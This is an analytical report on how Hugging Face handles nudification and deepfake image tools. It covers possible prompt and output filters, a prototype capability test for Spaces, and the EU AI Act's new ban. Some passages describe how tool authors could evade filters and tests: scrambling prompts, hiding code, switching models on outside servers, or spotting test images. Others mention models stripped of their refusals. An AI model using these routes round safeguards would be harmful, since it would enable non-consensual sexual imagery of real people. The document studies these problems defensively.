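Hugging Face does check uploaded models for malicious code. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide for the public, says the company works with a security firm, Protect AI, to scan them, and that users can see the result before they download anything. The scans don't show that the company could easily detect nudification tools, because finding malicious code in a file is a different problem from working out what an image model can draw. They also protect Hugging Face's own users, and most of the women in the pictures aren't users.

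Finally, Hassan asks how a person can notify the company that someone used a hosted tool to make NCII of them. The documented procedure starts from a particular repository, so the victim would have to identify it.

She also quotes an AI Forensics researcher who argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not free the company from responsibility for "predictable outcomes". For support, she cites an article on audio deepfakes by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that those who control the infrastructure for generative AI are well placed to limit its misuse and should take reasonable steps once they learn of it. Hugging Face knew of the misuse by then, since Transformer and 404 Media had both written about its deepfake models a year earlier.

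### After the summer

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have changed its content policy in response to the findings. ConductAtlas had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October 2026, and the version it held was dated 10 April 2025.

The date printed on the policy is weaker evidence than the captures. The version with that date includes the duty to minimise risk, which eSafety presented as new in November 2025. Either Hugging Face wrote the clause seven months before eSafety announced it, or it edits the policy without updating the date.

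The procedure for reporting a repository also stayed the same. Hugging Face described it, including the public discussion, in the same words in May 2026 as in September. Changes to the example code that authors copy, the search ranking, or the number of moderators wouldn't appear in either document. If the promised work on the "gap" was to help developers add filters, it wouldn't have required a new rule.

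The biggest change was Nvidia's agreement in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, nearly three times the $4.5 billion valuation that Transformer gave in July 2025. Nvidia was already an investor, and the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia would then both make the processors that run most Spaces and own the site that hosts them. The combined company would find it harder to claim that it lacked the money or engineers for moderation.

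### Uneven enforcement

Hugging Face's policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had more than 6,500 language models labelled as uncensored or "abliterated", meaning somebody had removed their tendency to refuse requests.

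In early October the company took down one of these, a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name labeled it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader kept another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site. That version had no such label in its name, and users had to accept conditions before downloading the files.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have consistently applied a rule that allows models without safeguards but bans those advertised for attacks, although such a rule would match the wording of its policy, which is about what a model is designed for. Stokel-Walker found models from other uploaders that were openly marketed for offensive use and still available in November. The makers of one said they had tested it producing working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one model and not the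 others.

The most likely explanation is that somebody alerted the company to that one model. This would fit what happened in July 2025, when Transformer sent the company links to deepfake files and it removed some of them. Tousignant said then that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", but did not answer when asked whether it was searching for such files or waiting for other people to report them. When Transformer sent links to the LoRAs of politicians in June 2026, the company did not comment before publication.

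404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier case in which the company took down several models that made China's president sing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. One of Hugging Face's founders personally removed a model, citing, among other reasons, the site's ban on impersonation without consent. If the company applied that rule consistently, it would have to delete nearly every celebrity LoRA, including the innocent ones, unless the celebrity had agreed.

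One removal among thousands of models is weak evidence, and cyberattack models are harder to judge than deepfake files. Security staff can use a model that writes attack code to test their own systems, so a moderator has to weigh a real benefit. A file whose name refers to nude pictures of a particular senator has no obvious comparable benefit, so if Hugging Face left such files up for months, the difficulty of the judgement can't have been the reason.

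### The company's side

Hugging Face reasonably argues that models are harder to moderate than photographs. A moderator can usually tell whether a picture is sexual, though not always whether the person in it consented. A model could produce an enormous range of pictures, so the moderator has to guess which ones people will ask for. In the 2023 announcement, Hugging Face said that the risks of AI systems need deeper analysis than those of static content.

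The number of uploads also makes review harder. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 1.5 million Spaces, they would need 125,000 hours, or about 70 people working full time for a year. That would be a serious expense for Hugging Face, whose annual revenue Transformer put at about $100 million in June 2026. Staff would also have to review a Space again every time its creator changed the code.

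But moderators don't have to treat all Spaces alike. One person could spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 most-liked image editors and finish within a week. Some of the worst tools were even easier to find. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that a simple search on the site returned Spaces made specifically for undressing people. The volume of uploads explains why the company misses obscure files with meaningless names, but not why it missed Spaces that turn up in a simple search.

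Hugging Face also holds authors responsible for their work. Its terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces, make users "solely responsible for the Content you post". This is partly fair, because the author chose the model and could have added a filter in an afternoon. But it has largely failed to prevent harm, since hardly any authors added one. It is also harder to justify for Spaces than for downloads, because Spaces often generate the images on Hugging Face's own processors.

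The case for open access is more substantial. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues against treating release as "all-or-nothing", because whether a model does good or harm depends on context, and finer controls let people share work with less risk. Openness also helps outsiders find problems. AI Forensics could audit the filters only because most authors publish their code, and it could not have done so with a commercial image service.

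Defenders of open models often also argue that determined people will get harmful tools anyway. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the result to everyone. The difference is probably larger for NCII, because many of the people who want a nude picture of a classmate couldn't set up an image model at home, and a Space lets them use one in the browser.

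The company's staff must also have known about the harm. After fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online in 2024, five employees, including the chief ethics scientist and a legal counsel, wrote *How to Stop Deepfake Porn Using AI* for Teen Vogue. Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" and wrote that, as women working in AI, they had all experienced inappropriate sexualisation.

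They also wrote that "responsibility lies with society as a whole", a line that Transformer quoted against the company a year later. Their employer, Hugging Face, can delete files from its site and require a filter on its Spaces, which society as a whole can't do, although many people contribute to the abuse, from the developers who train the models to the men who upload the photographs.

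## Whether the platform could filter requests or test its tools

Paul Bouchaud and Hugging Face disagree about what the company could do without relying on Space authors to add filters. Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily check both the requests and the resulting images, but the company has reportedly said that it can't do this across the platform. In a technical note published a week later, Bouchaud and Faddoul wrote that some people had defended the company's position by arguing that Spaces consist of arbitrary code written by users. The note doesn't name these people, but their argument is the most concrete reason anyone has given for thinking platform-wide checks are impossible.

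The argument has some merit. A company that runs a single image service writes the program that receives each request, so it knows where to find the text and can check it before the model runs. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million programs written by other people, and each can handle text and pictures in its own way. Some also send the work to outside companies.

### Checking requests and pictures in transit

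A platform-wide request filter would sit between the visitor's browser and the Space author's program. It would need the visitor's text and preferably the uploaded picture. Hugging Face is well placed to get both because it serves Spaces from its own web domain.

Recognising a sexual request is the easier part. AI Forensics used a free model, Gemma 4, to sort the decoy requests in 33 languages, and a filter would sort requests in much the same way before the image model ran. The filter would make mistakes, but it could still stop a plain instruction to undress someone.

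Finding the request can be harder. A Space built for undressing people may have no text box. The visitor uploads a photograph and presses a button, and the author's code supplies the instruction. A request filter would then receive only a picture of a clothed woman, with no indication of the coming edit. An author could also scramble the visitor's text in the browser and unscramble it inside the Space.

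An output scanner would check the finished picture on its way back to the visitor. It would work regardless of how the instruction was worded or who wrote it, so it would also cover a Space with only a button. It would need the original upload to tell whether the person is the same. It would also need to read the returned picture, but the author's program might return a link to a picture on another company's server or use a format that the scanner can't read.

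Hugging Face is therefore right if it means that an author could get around any filter it built. But most authors probably aren't trying to. Many copied example code that had no filter, and a default filter would work for them.

The obvious place for a filter is Gradio, a free framework for building AI demos. Hugging Face has owned it since 2021. A developer writes a function that takes, say, a picture and some text and returns a new picture, and Gradio builds the web page around it. The developer has to declare which inputs are text and which are pictures, so a filter built into Gradio could find them. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most "trending", or about 46, used Gradio.

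A default filter could cover most of the popular image editors. The other nine or so Spaces would need something else, and an author could still remove the filter or stay on an old version of Gradio, so it could never cover every Space on the site.

### How the August prototype works

Bouchaud and Faddoul built a program that tests whether a Space can produce NCII, without intercepting anyone's requests. It uses the Space as a visitor would, so it doesn't need the source code or the author's help.

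Gradio makes this possible by automatically giving each application a second interface, for programs instead of people. According to its *API Page*, Gradio generates this interface from the author's functions, along with a page that documents it. A testing program can look up which inputs a Space expects, submit a picture and an instruction, and collect the result. Hugging Face's *Spaces as API endpoints* says every Gradio Space is available this way, but Gradio says "almost any", and Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that some Spaces can't be tested automatically.

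Arbitrary code complicates the test too, but less seriously. One editor needs only a picture and a sentence, while another also requires the user to paint over the area to change or choose a style from a menu. Developers can also give the functions any names they like. A testing program has to work out what each input is for, and a person may have to set up the test for Spaces where the program fails to do so.

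After the Space returns a picture, the program checks it for sexual content and for the original face. For the first check, Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest NudeNet, which locates exposed body parts, or a classifier based on CLIP, the model behind the Stable Diffusion safety checker. The classifier evaluates the picture as a whole.

For the face, they suggest ArcFace, an open-source model that converts a face into a list of numbers, or the DeepFace library, which packages ArcFace with several similar models. ArcFace learned to give similar numbers to two pictures of one person by training on many photographs of the same people. The program can then compare two faces using the same cosine measure as the safety checker.

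If $x$ is the test picture, $y$ the picture that comes back, $f$ the face model and $s$ the score for sexual content, the program flags the Space when

$$\cos(f(x), f(y)) > \tau_{\text{face}} \quad \text{and} \quad s(y) > \tau_{\text{sex}}$$

Both conditions are needed because a nude picture of someone else isn't NCII of the woman in the test picture, and a picture of her in a different coat isn't sexual. Bouchaud and Faddoul describe the two checks but don't give their thresholds, so the following example uses invented scores and invented thresholds of 0.5 for the face and 0.7 for sexual content.

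| Picture returned by the Space | Face similarity | Sexual-content score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, now topless | 0.82 | 0.93 | Yes |
| The woman in a red coat | 0.88 | 0.04 | No |
| A nude woman with a different face | 0.21 | 0.95 | No |
| The woman, topless, with her head turned away | 0.46 | 0.94 | No |
| The woman, clothed, in a sexual pose | 0.85 | 0.35 | No |

In the fourth case, the program misses a picture that her friends might easily recognise. Lowering the face threshold to 0.4 would catch it but also increase the risk of matching a stranger who looks like her.

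The seven July edits would probably have passed the face check, because TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) reports that they preserved the woman's face and position. One test edit is not enough to show that a Space is safe, because results vary between attempts. If a Space undresses the woman in 30% of attempts, a single test has a 70% chance of missing it, and the chance that five independent tests all miss it is about 17%.

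The program found "multiple" capable Spaces on Hugging Face, but Bouchaud and Faddoul give neither a count nor an error rate. In an update to their project page, Bouchaud and Semenzin conclude that automatic detection is "technically feasible" and that using such a system would substantially reduce the risks. Detection is clearly feasible, because the program found real Spaces, but how much it would reduce the risks depends on how many capable Spaces it misses and what Hugging Face does about the ones it finds. Testing the 55 trending editors by hand and comparing the results with the program's would have given a first estimate of how many it misses, and would have taken perhaps two days.

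### What the two checks can't detect

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the face threshold is arbitrary and that ordinary nudity detection misses some abuse, such as putting a clothed woman in a sexual pose. They call the method "a reasonable first filter" and expect to revise it as people find ways around it.

The face check also fails when no face is uploaded for comparison, such as when someone names a celebrity and the model generates her likeness from its training. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises celebrities, but consider the gap minor because so few of the decoy requests concerned public figures. That reasoning works for image editors like their decoys, where people upload a photograph, but less well for Spaces that generate images from text, especially with a LoRA of an actress, because their users don't need to upload one.

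No detector can tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. If a woman makes a topless version of her own photograph, the detector gives it the same scores as it would if a stranger had made it. A platform that scanned live traffic would have to block both pictures, allow both, or ask for proof of consent.

This is less of a problem for testing Spaces, because the woman in the test picture doesn't exist and the test evaluates a tool rather than a user. Hugging Face could ask a flagged Space's author to add a filter without accusing anyone of abuse. An author who runs a service for consenting adults could explain how the service verifies consent, and Hugging Face could decide whether to believe the explanation.

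Live scanning could also wrongly flag edits in which the tool undressed nobody, a problem that a well-chosen test picture avoids. If a user uploads a nude self-portrait and asks for a new background, the result has the same face and a high sexual-content score. To avoid this error, the scanner would have to score the original as well and look for an increase.

### False alarms at the scale of the platform

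Even a good scanner would often be wrong if it checked every picture on the site. Suppose that Spaces return a million pictures a day, and that a scanner detects 95% of sexualised edits of people and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. These numbers are invented. If sexualised edits make up a share $p$ of the pictures, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95p}{0.95p + 0.02(1-p)}$$

| Sexualised edits as a share of all pictures | Correct flags per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
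|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 579,500 | 7,800 | 99% |
| 30% | 285,000 | 14,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |

The 61% is the share of decoy requests that sought to sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. The second row uses roughly half that share, in case established editors attract fewer such requests. The bottom two rows are guesses for the whole platform, which also has Spaces for tasks such as enlarging pictures and designing logos.

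At 1%, about two thirds of the flagged pictures would be harmless. At ten seconds each, employees would spend 55 hours a day reviewing the false alarms alone. If Hugging Face scanned only image editors, most of the flags would be correct, and the company could reasonably block pictures without reviewing each one. A platform-wide scan is therefore a poor design even where it is possible, and the company can reject it and still scan image editors.

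Testing Spaces in advance produces far fewer false alarms, because there are fewer Spaces than pictures. If 5,000 image editors couldn't undress anyone and the test wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would produce 100 false alarms. One person could look through the 100 pictures in about an hour.

### Privacy and cost

To scan live traffic, Hugging Face would have to process users' photographs, including family pictures and medical images. Comparing the uploaded face with the returned one doesn't require anyone's name, and the scanner could discard both pictures immediately afterwards. Recognising celebrities is more intrusive, because the scanner would have to compare every uploaded face with a database of known people. The capability test doesn't need users' photographs, because it uses only invented people.

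The test takes computing time. Gradio warns developers that Hugging Face may limit them if they send too many requests to a Space, and suggests copying the Space instead. An outside group like AI Forensics therefore has to test slowly or pay for its own processors. Hugging Face sets the limits and could exempt its own tests.

The computing needed to test the tools would be cheap for a company of Hugging Face's size. Testing one image editor with ten one-minute runs on the most expensive processor Hugging Face rents out, at $23.50 an hour, would cost about $3.90 at the retail price. If the site has 10,000 working image editors, which is a guess, testing them all would cost about $39,000, and repeating the tests monthly would cost about $470,000 a year. Most editors need a much cheaper processor. Engineers' salaries and the time spent on appeals from authors would probably cost more than the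 computing.

### Spaces that change after the test

The author of a Space can replace its model or code at any time, so a Space that passes the test can later be changed to undress people in images. Hugging Face could repeat the test whenever it rebuilds a Space after a code change.

This wouldn't detect every change. In the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*, the user yoinked complained that one Space didn't contain its real code. The Space loaded the code from a secret setting that only its owner could see, so visitors couldn't inspect it or tell whether it had changed between uses. A Space can also send pictures to an outside server, where the owner can switch models without changing anything on Hugging Face.

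Repeated tests at random times would catch some of these changes. They would also work on hidden code, which a source-code audit can't assess, as long as the Space behaves the same way for the tester as for everyone else. But like the phone apps with hidden deepfake generators, a Space could hide what it does whenever it recognised a known test image or account, so a tester would have to vary both. If an author does disguise a tool this way, it's clear that the tool isn't an ordinary photo editor, which should make the decision to remove it easier.

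### Why nobody can run the same test with a child

The prototype works by making a nude image and then examining it. If a tester ran it on a picture of a child and the Space produced a nude image, the tester would have made CSAM. In most countries whose laws cover AI-generated material, this is a crime even if the aim was to improve safety, and the tester couldn't keep the image as evidence.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an exception through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test whether models can produce CSAM. The plan also covered tests of safeguards against extreme pornography and NCII. A British authorisation wouldn't protect a tester from prosecution in another country, which matters for a platform with offices and processors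 in several countries.

Other researchers are looking for ways to check models without generating images. Africa and colleagues, for instance, examined the parameters of LoRA files. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a broader framework for finding out whether somebody has adapted a diffusion model using illegal images. It notes that investigators must not generate any images from the suspect model and that the words that trigger the illegal content may be disguised. The framework combines several kinds of evidence, including the model's parameters, but the paper leaves controlled experiments to future work.

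Such methods might identify a model that someone deliberately trained on CSAM. They are less suited to a general image editor, which might be able to alter a photo to make a child appear nude without having been trained on illegal images, by combining what it learned about children and about nude adults.

For those editors, Hugging Face could treat the adult test as a warning. If a Space undresses a pictured adult and also makes harmless edits to pictures of children, it would be prudent to assume that it might undress a child, unless its author can point to a specific safeguard. This is only an inference, and it would be wrong for a model whose developer had trained it to treat children differently. But a filter that blocks all nudity is the remedy in either case, so the company could act without settling the question first.

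A request filter avoids these legal difficulties because it can stop a request before the tool makes a picture. A text filter that looked for references to children would miss requests where only the uploaded picture shows a child, as in one of the decoy requests. A filter that blocked all requests for nudity would stop those too.

### Downloads, and what other hosts do

None of these checks affects a person who downloads a model and runs it at home. Hawkins and colleagues regard downloadable models and the sites that distribute them as the root cause of the abuse. But Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that people usually make such pictures through online services, not on their own computers, so checks on Spaces could still prevent some of the abuse.

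Hugging Face could also apply the capability test to models. Many Spaces may run the same few models, so testing one model could identify a group of Spaces to check first. The company could also use the result to restrict access to the model's download page or make the page less prominent. Scanning the sample pictures on model pages would be even simpler. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan notes that Hugging Face lets model creators display examples of generated images there. A scan would catch careless uploaders, but probably not those who display only suggestive samples, as Benjamin Shultz found some do.

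Civitai dealt with downloads by banning all models of real people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the decision and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models its researchers had studied. Under such a ban, moderators don't have to judge whether a file is meant for sexual pictures. But the ban also removes harmless files, and it doesn't cover general image editors, which don't depict anyone in particular until a user uploads a photograph.

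Civitai had earlier tried filtering requests to its own image generator. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a filter that blocked certain celebrities' names when combined with sexual terms. When 404 Media tried it, the filter stopped requests for two famous singers but let through sexual requests for other celebrities. A list of names will always have gaps, and it would do little to protect classmates and colleagues who have no public profile. Civitai could add the filter without anyone else's agreement because it ran the generator itself.

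The same article reports that OctoML, which had supplied computing for Civitai's generator, ended its business relationship with Civitai. A company that supplies processors can therefore refuse to run a service even if it didn't write the code or train the model. Hugging Face supplies the processors for Spaces on its free service.

Replicate's default safety checker is probably the best example for Hugging Face to follow, since Replicate also runs models that its users have adapted. Hugging Face could likewise require Gradio's default filter in any Space that fails the capability test, and withhold its free processors until the author turns the filter on.

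## European Union law and the new ban on nudification tools

Until 2 December 2026, no EU law expressly required an image editor to have a filter to prevent it from undressing people. Since then, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that make NCII or CSAM, including general-purpose editors that lack adequate safeguards. The seven models that undressed a woman in AI Forensics' tests fit that description fairly well. It is much less clear who is legally responsible for a Space that runs one of them.

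### From the Grok scandal to the ban

The AI Act already prohibited some practices, such as social scoring, but not sexual deepfakes. The pressure to add them came largely from the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Grok gained picture-editing functions in late December 2025, and users flooded X with sexual deepfakes of women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the number of sexualised images at 3 million in 11 days.

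On 5 January a spokesperson for the European Commission called the fake images of minors "illegal" and "disgusting", according to AFP (2026). Authorities soon opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and under EU data protection law. But AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated systems, supported a ban on the tools that make such images, arguing that the Digital Services Act mainly deals with how the images spread.

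In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. National governments were also working on a ban, and comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) show them discussing a Spanish proposal in February. Belgium supported its aim but didn't want the proposal to hold up the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that otherwise mostly simplified the AI Act and postponed deadlines.

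Negotiators had reached a provisional deal by 8 May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Parliament approved the package on 16 June, and Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives the vote as 423 to 57. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) dates the Council's endorsement to 29 June. The package entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December to give companies time to adapt.

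In the findings AI Forensics published on 28 July, Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that the package still required formal adoption by the Council, but the Council had already endorsed it four weeks earlier. They gave the correct start date for the ban.

### What the ban prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act. The first prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures, video or sound showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or showing such a person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers CSAM, regardless of consent.

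The ban applies to a provider, roughly the person or company that supplies the system, in two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, which covers a website or Space that advertises undressing.

The second situation concerns tools made for other purposes. The ban covers them if NCII or CSAM is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and if they lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

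The recitals, the explanatory notes that precede a regulation's binding articles, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, filtering outputs, and providing a system for reporting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They therefore don't have to be perfect, and Köver notes that users can get around the filters of OpenAI and Google too.

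The definition of intimate parts is narrow, covering genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A bikini picture is outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity, even if the woman was fully clothed in the original photograph. Much of what Grok produced during the scandal was of this kind, so many of the pictures that led to the ban would fall outside it. The ban also doesn't cover removing a hijab or, in most cases, putting a clothed woman in a sexualised pose.

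Another exception allows edits to existing nude pictures if they don't increase the exposure or change the sexual activity shown. For example, someone can still put a new background behind a nude self-portrait.

For CSAM, the only exception is a "without right" defence under national law. The recitals say this can include legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. This could permit testing an image editor with a picture of a child, but only in a country whose criminal law already allows it.

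### The ban applied to an image-editing Space

Most of the leading editors that AI Forensics examined were general tools, so a regulator would have to rely on the second situation. The regulator could easily show that NCII is foreseeable, because about 61% of the requests to the decoy Spaces were attempts to sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and the press has reported on the problem since at least 2025.

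The July test is good evidence that no technical modification is necessary, because the researchers typed six plain words. It is weaker evidence that the outcome is reproducible, because Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say how often they ran each model. A regulator could settle that in an afternoon by repeating the request with several pictures, which could again show invented women. This would show what the tool does with a portrait without creating NCII, since nobody in the pictures would be identifiable.

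The code audit suggests that very few popular Spaces have a filter, though it could miss protections that run on another company's servers. Hugging Face's menu for reporting a Space arguably counts as one of the safeguards in the recitals. But the menu can't reliably prevent anything by itself, because it works only after someone complains.

A Space that uses the old Stable Diffusion safety checker is a harder case. The checker is unreliable, and better detectors now exist. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires measures that are reasonable for the specific system, so the Space's author could argue that the checker is reasonable for a free demo. A regulator could answer that the state of the art has improved since 2022.

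### Who the provider is

The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. The Digital Omnibus did not change this definition. At least three parties could be the provider of a Space.

The Space author is the most natural candidate for the provider. Under the AI Act's original recitals, a model isn't an AI system on its own and becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Space author adds the interface, decides whether to include a filter, and publishes the result under their own username. On this reading, thousands of hobbyists are providers under EU law, most of them probably without knowing it. Living outside the EU doesn't exempt them, because the Act applies to providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments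 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The ban refers to a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities", which supports holding the model developer responsible, because a Space author who copies 20 lines of example code has no influence over the training. Many developers also publish their own demo Space, which makes them the provider of that Space regardless. But a developer who releases only the parameters can argue that the ban concerns systems and that the parameters are not a system.

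This distinction matters even more for LoRAs. A file named for nude pictures of a particular senator has an obvious purpose, but it can't produce images until somebody combines it with a model and software. The ban would apply to the person who built that combination for others to use, and perhaps not to the person who uploaded the file. The best counterargument is that the recitals mention "open-source releases" as one way of distributing a system, so the legislators had downloads in mind as well as websites. A release that includes both a model and ready-to-run software looks much more like a system than a LoRA alone does.

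Hugging Face has a good argument that it isn't the provider of other people's Spaces. It didn't write or commission their code, and each Space carries its author's name. If the company has any role under the AI Act, it may be that of a distributor, meaning someone in the supply chain other than the provider who makes a system available. But the ban prohibits placing a system on the market, which the AI Act defines as making it available for the first time, and a distributor usually gets involved after that.

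The opposing argument is that a Space is available only because Hugging Face builds it, puts it on its own website and often generates the images on its own processors. Under the recitals, more is also expected of providers who keep effective control of a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface". That description fits Hugging Face's technical position, but the passage applies only to those who are already providers, so it can't make a host a provider. A court would probably hold the Space author responsible first, and Hugging Face only for Spaces that the company or its staff publish in its name.

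### Free demos and open-source licences

A system is on the market if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge, so a free demo can count. A company that publishes a free Space to advertise its model is almost certainly engaged in commercial activity.

A student who publishes a Space for fun may not be supplying it commercially. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. A regulator could reply that a Space is hardly occasional if it is online all year on a commercial platform and has thousands of visitors. It could also argue that the student "put into service" the system, since the definition of that term doesn't mention commercial activity. But the definition does require supply to a "deployer" or for the supplier's own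 use, and it is doubtful whether private visitors count as deployers.

The same doubt affects the ban on use. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 prohibits use only where a deployer acts for the purpose of making the material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, the ban wouldn't apply to a teenager who uses an app on his laptop to make a nude image of a classmate, although Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app to make such material. One could argue that abusing another person isn't purely personal, especially if he sends the picture to others, but criminal law is the more obvious way to deal with him.

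The AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5, which contains the new ban. An open licence is therefore no defence for a Space. It may still affect how much the provider has to do, because under the recitals, corrective measures must be reasonable in light of how the system was released. A Space author can change the code for every visitor at once, whereas the developer of a downloadable model can't update copies on other people's computers.

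AlgorithmWatch has warned against holding open-source developers liable for every misuse by others, Köver reports. It argues that this would cripple free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. According to Köver, the rules take this concern into account, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This is consistent with Article 5's condition about significant technical modification, though it isn't explicit there.

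It is unclear how much a person has to change for a modification to count as significant. Retraining a model on pornography surely counts, but switching off a safety checker by changing one line of code probably doesn't. A developer whose only safeguard can be removed that easily may therefore remain responsible.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they find the present text inadequate on this point. They also want the ban to cover "gateway" pages, which link a named woman's biography or portrait to a nudification tool. The user-written pages on Hugging Face that compare undressing services serve a similar purpose, but the AI Act ban doesn't apply to them because they are text.

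Creators of older Spaces could also argue that the ban does not cover them. If "placing on the market" refers only to the first time a tool is made available, a Space that went online in June 2026 was placed on the market before the ban applied. This reading would make the ban nearly useless against existing tools. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss read the ban differently, writing that the practices must have ceased by 2 December. The recitals support the lawyers' reading, since providers have to keep correcting misuse after release.

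The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December, announces draft guidelines on such questions, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version won't settle them, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission gave that reason when it described its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding.

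### Fines and enforcement

Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies.

Seven percent of Hugging Face's roughly $100 million in revenue is $7 million. The company is probably too big for the rule on small companies, so if a court treated it as a provider, the limit on its fine would be €35 million, more than a third of a year's revenue. After Nvidia completes its purchase, a regulator might count Nvidia's turnover as well, which would make the limit far higher. A hobbyist with a free Space won't face fines close to these amounts, because the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate.

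National authorities enforce most of the ban. In Germany, the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver. The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large platform. A developer's demo of its own model might therefore come under the AI Office, while a national authority would deal with a hobbyist's Space that runs the same model.

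Pursuing authors one by one would be slow because they live all over the world, many use pseudonyms, and anyone can copy a public Space after its author takes it down. But individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. A group like AI Forensics could submit test results for a list of Spaces without waiting for a victim to come forward.

### Hugging Face as a host

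Hugging Face's own responsibility depends more on the Digital Services Act. Under the Act, a hosting provider isn't liable for illegal material its users store, as long as it doesn't know about the material and quickly removes or blocks it after finding out. A host is treated as knowing once it receives a notice precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Shultz and colleagues criticise the Act for setting no fixed deadline for removal.

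Authorities may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store. A host that checks voluntarily doesn't lose its exemption from liability merely by doing so. Hugging Face could therefore run a capability test on its Spaces without giving up the exemption. It would have to act on whatever the test found, though, which gives companies a legal reason to avoid testing.

The AI Act leaves these rules in place, but the new ban makes them more useful against nudification tools. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful activity. Before December, it was hard to argue that an unfiltered image editor was itself illegal in the EU, although some of the pictures people made with it were. Now a Space can be illegal because of what it does, so a notice about it can trigger the duty to act. The Commission seems to take this view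 of phone apps, since its press release refers to downloading "illegal apps".

A complaint about a Space that openly offers to undress people should need only a link and a screenshot. For a general editor, the person complaining would have to show that it undresses people and lacks adequate safeguards, and results from several test pictures would help. The finding that seven of nine models complied is too general to support a complaint unless Hugging Face also received the names of the Spaces. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court of Justice held that a platform's general awareness that people use it illegally doesn't amount to knowledge of particular illegal content.

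The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as a very large online platform, which must also assess and reduce the risks it creates for society and pay for an independent audit. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated Hugging Face. Nvidia's figure of 18 million users worldwide is far below the threshold, although it may leave out visitors without an account, who would count toward it. A general duty to reduce risk would suit this problem better than notices about individual Spaces, but Hugging Face probably has no such duty.

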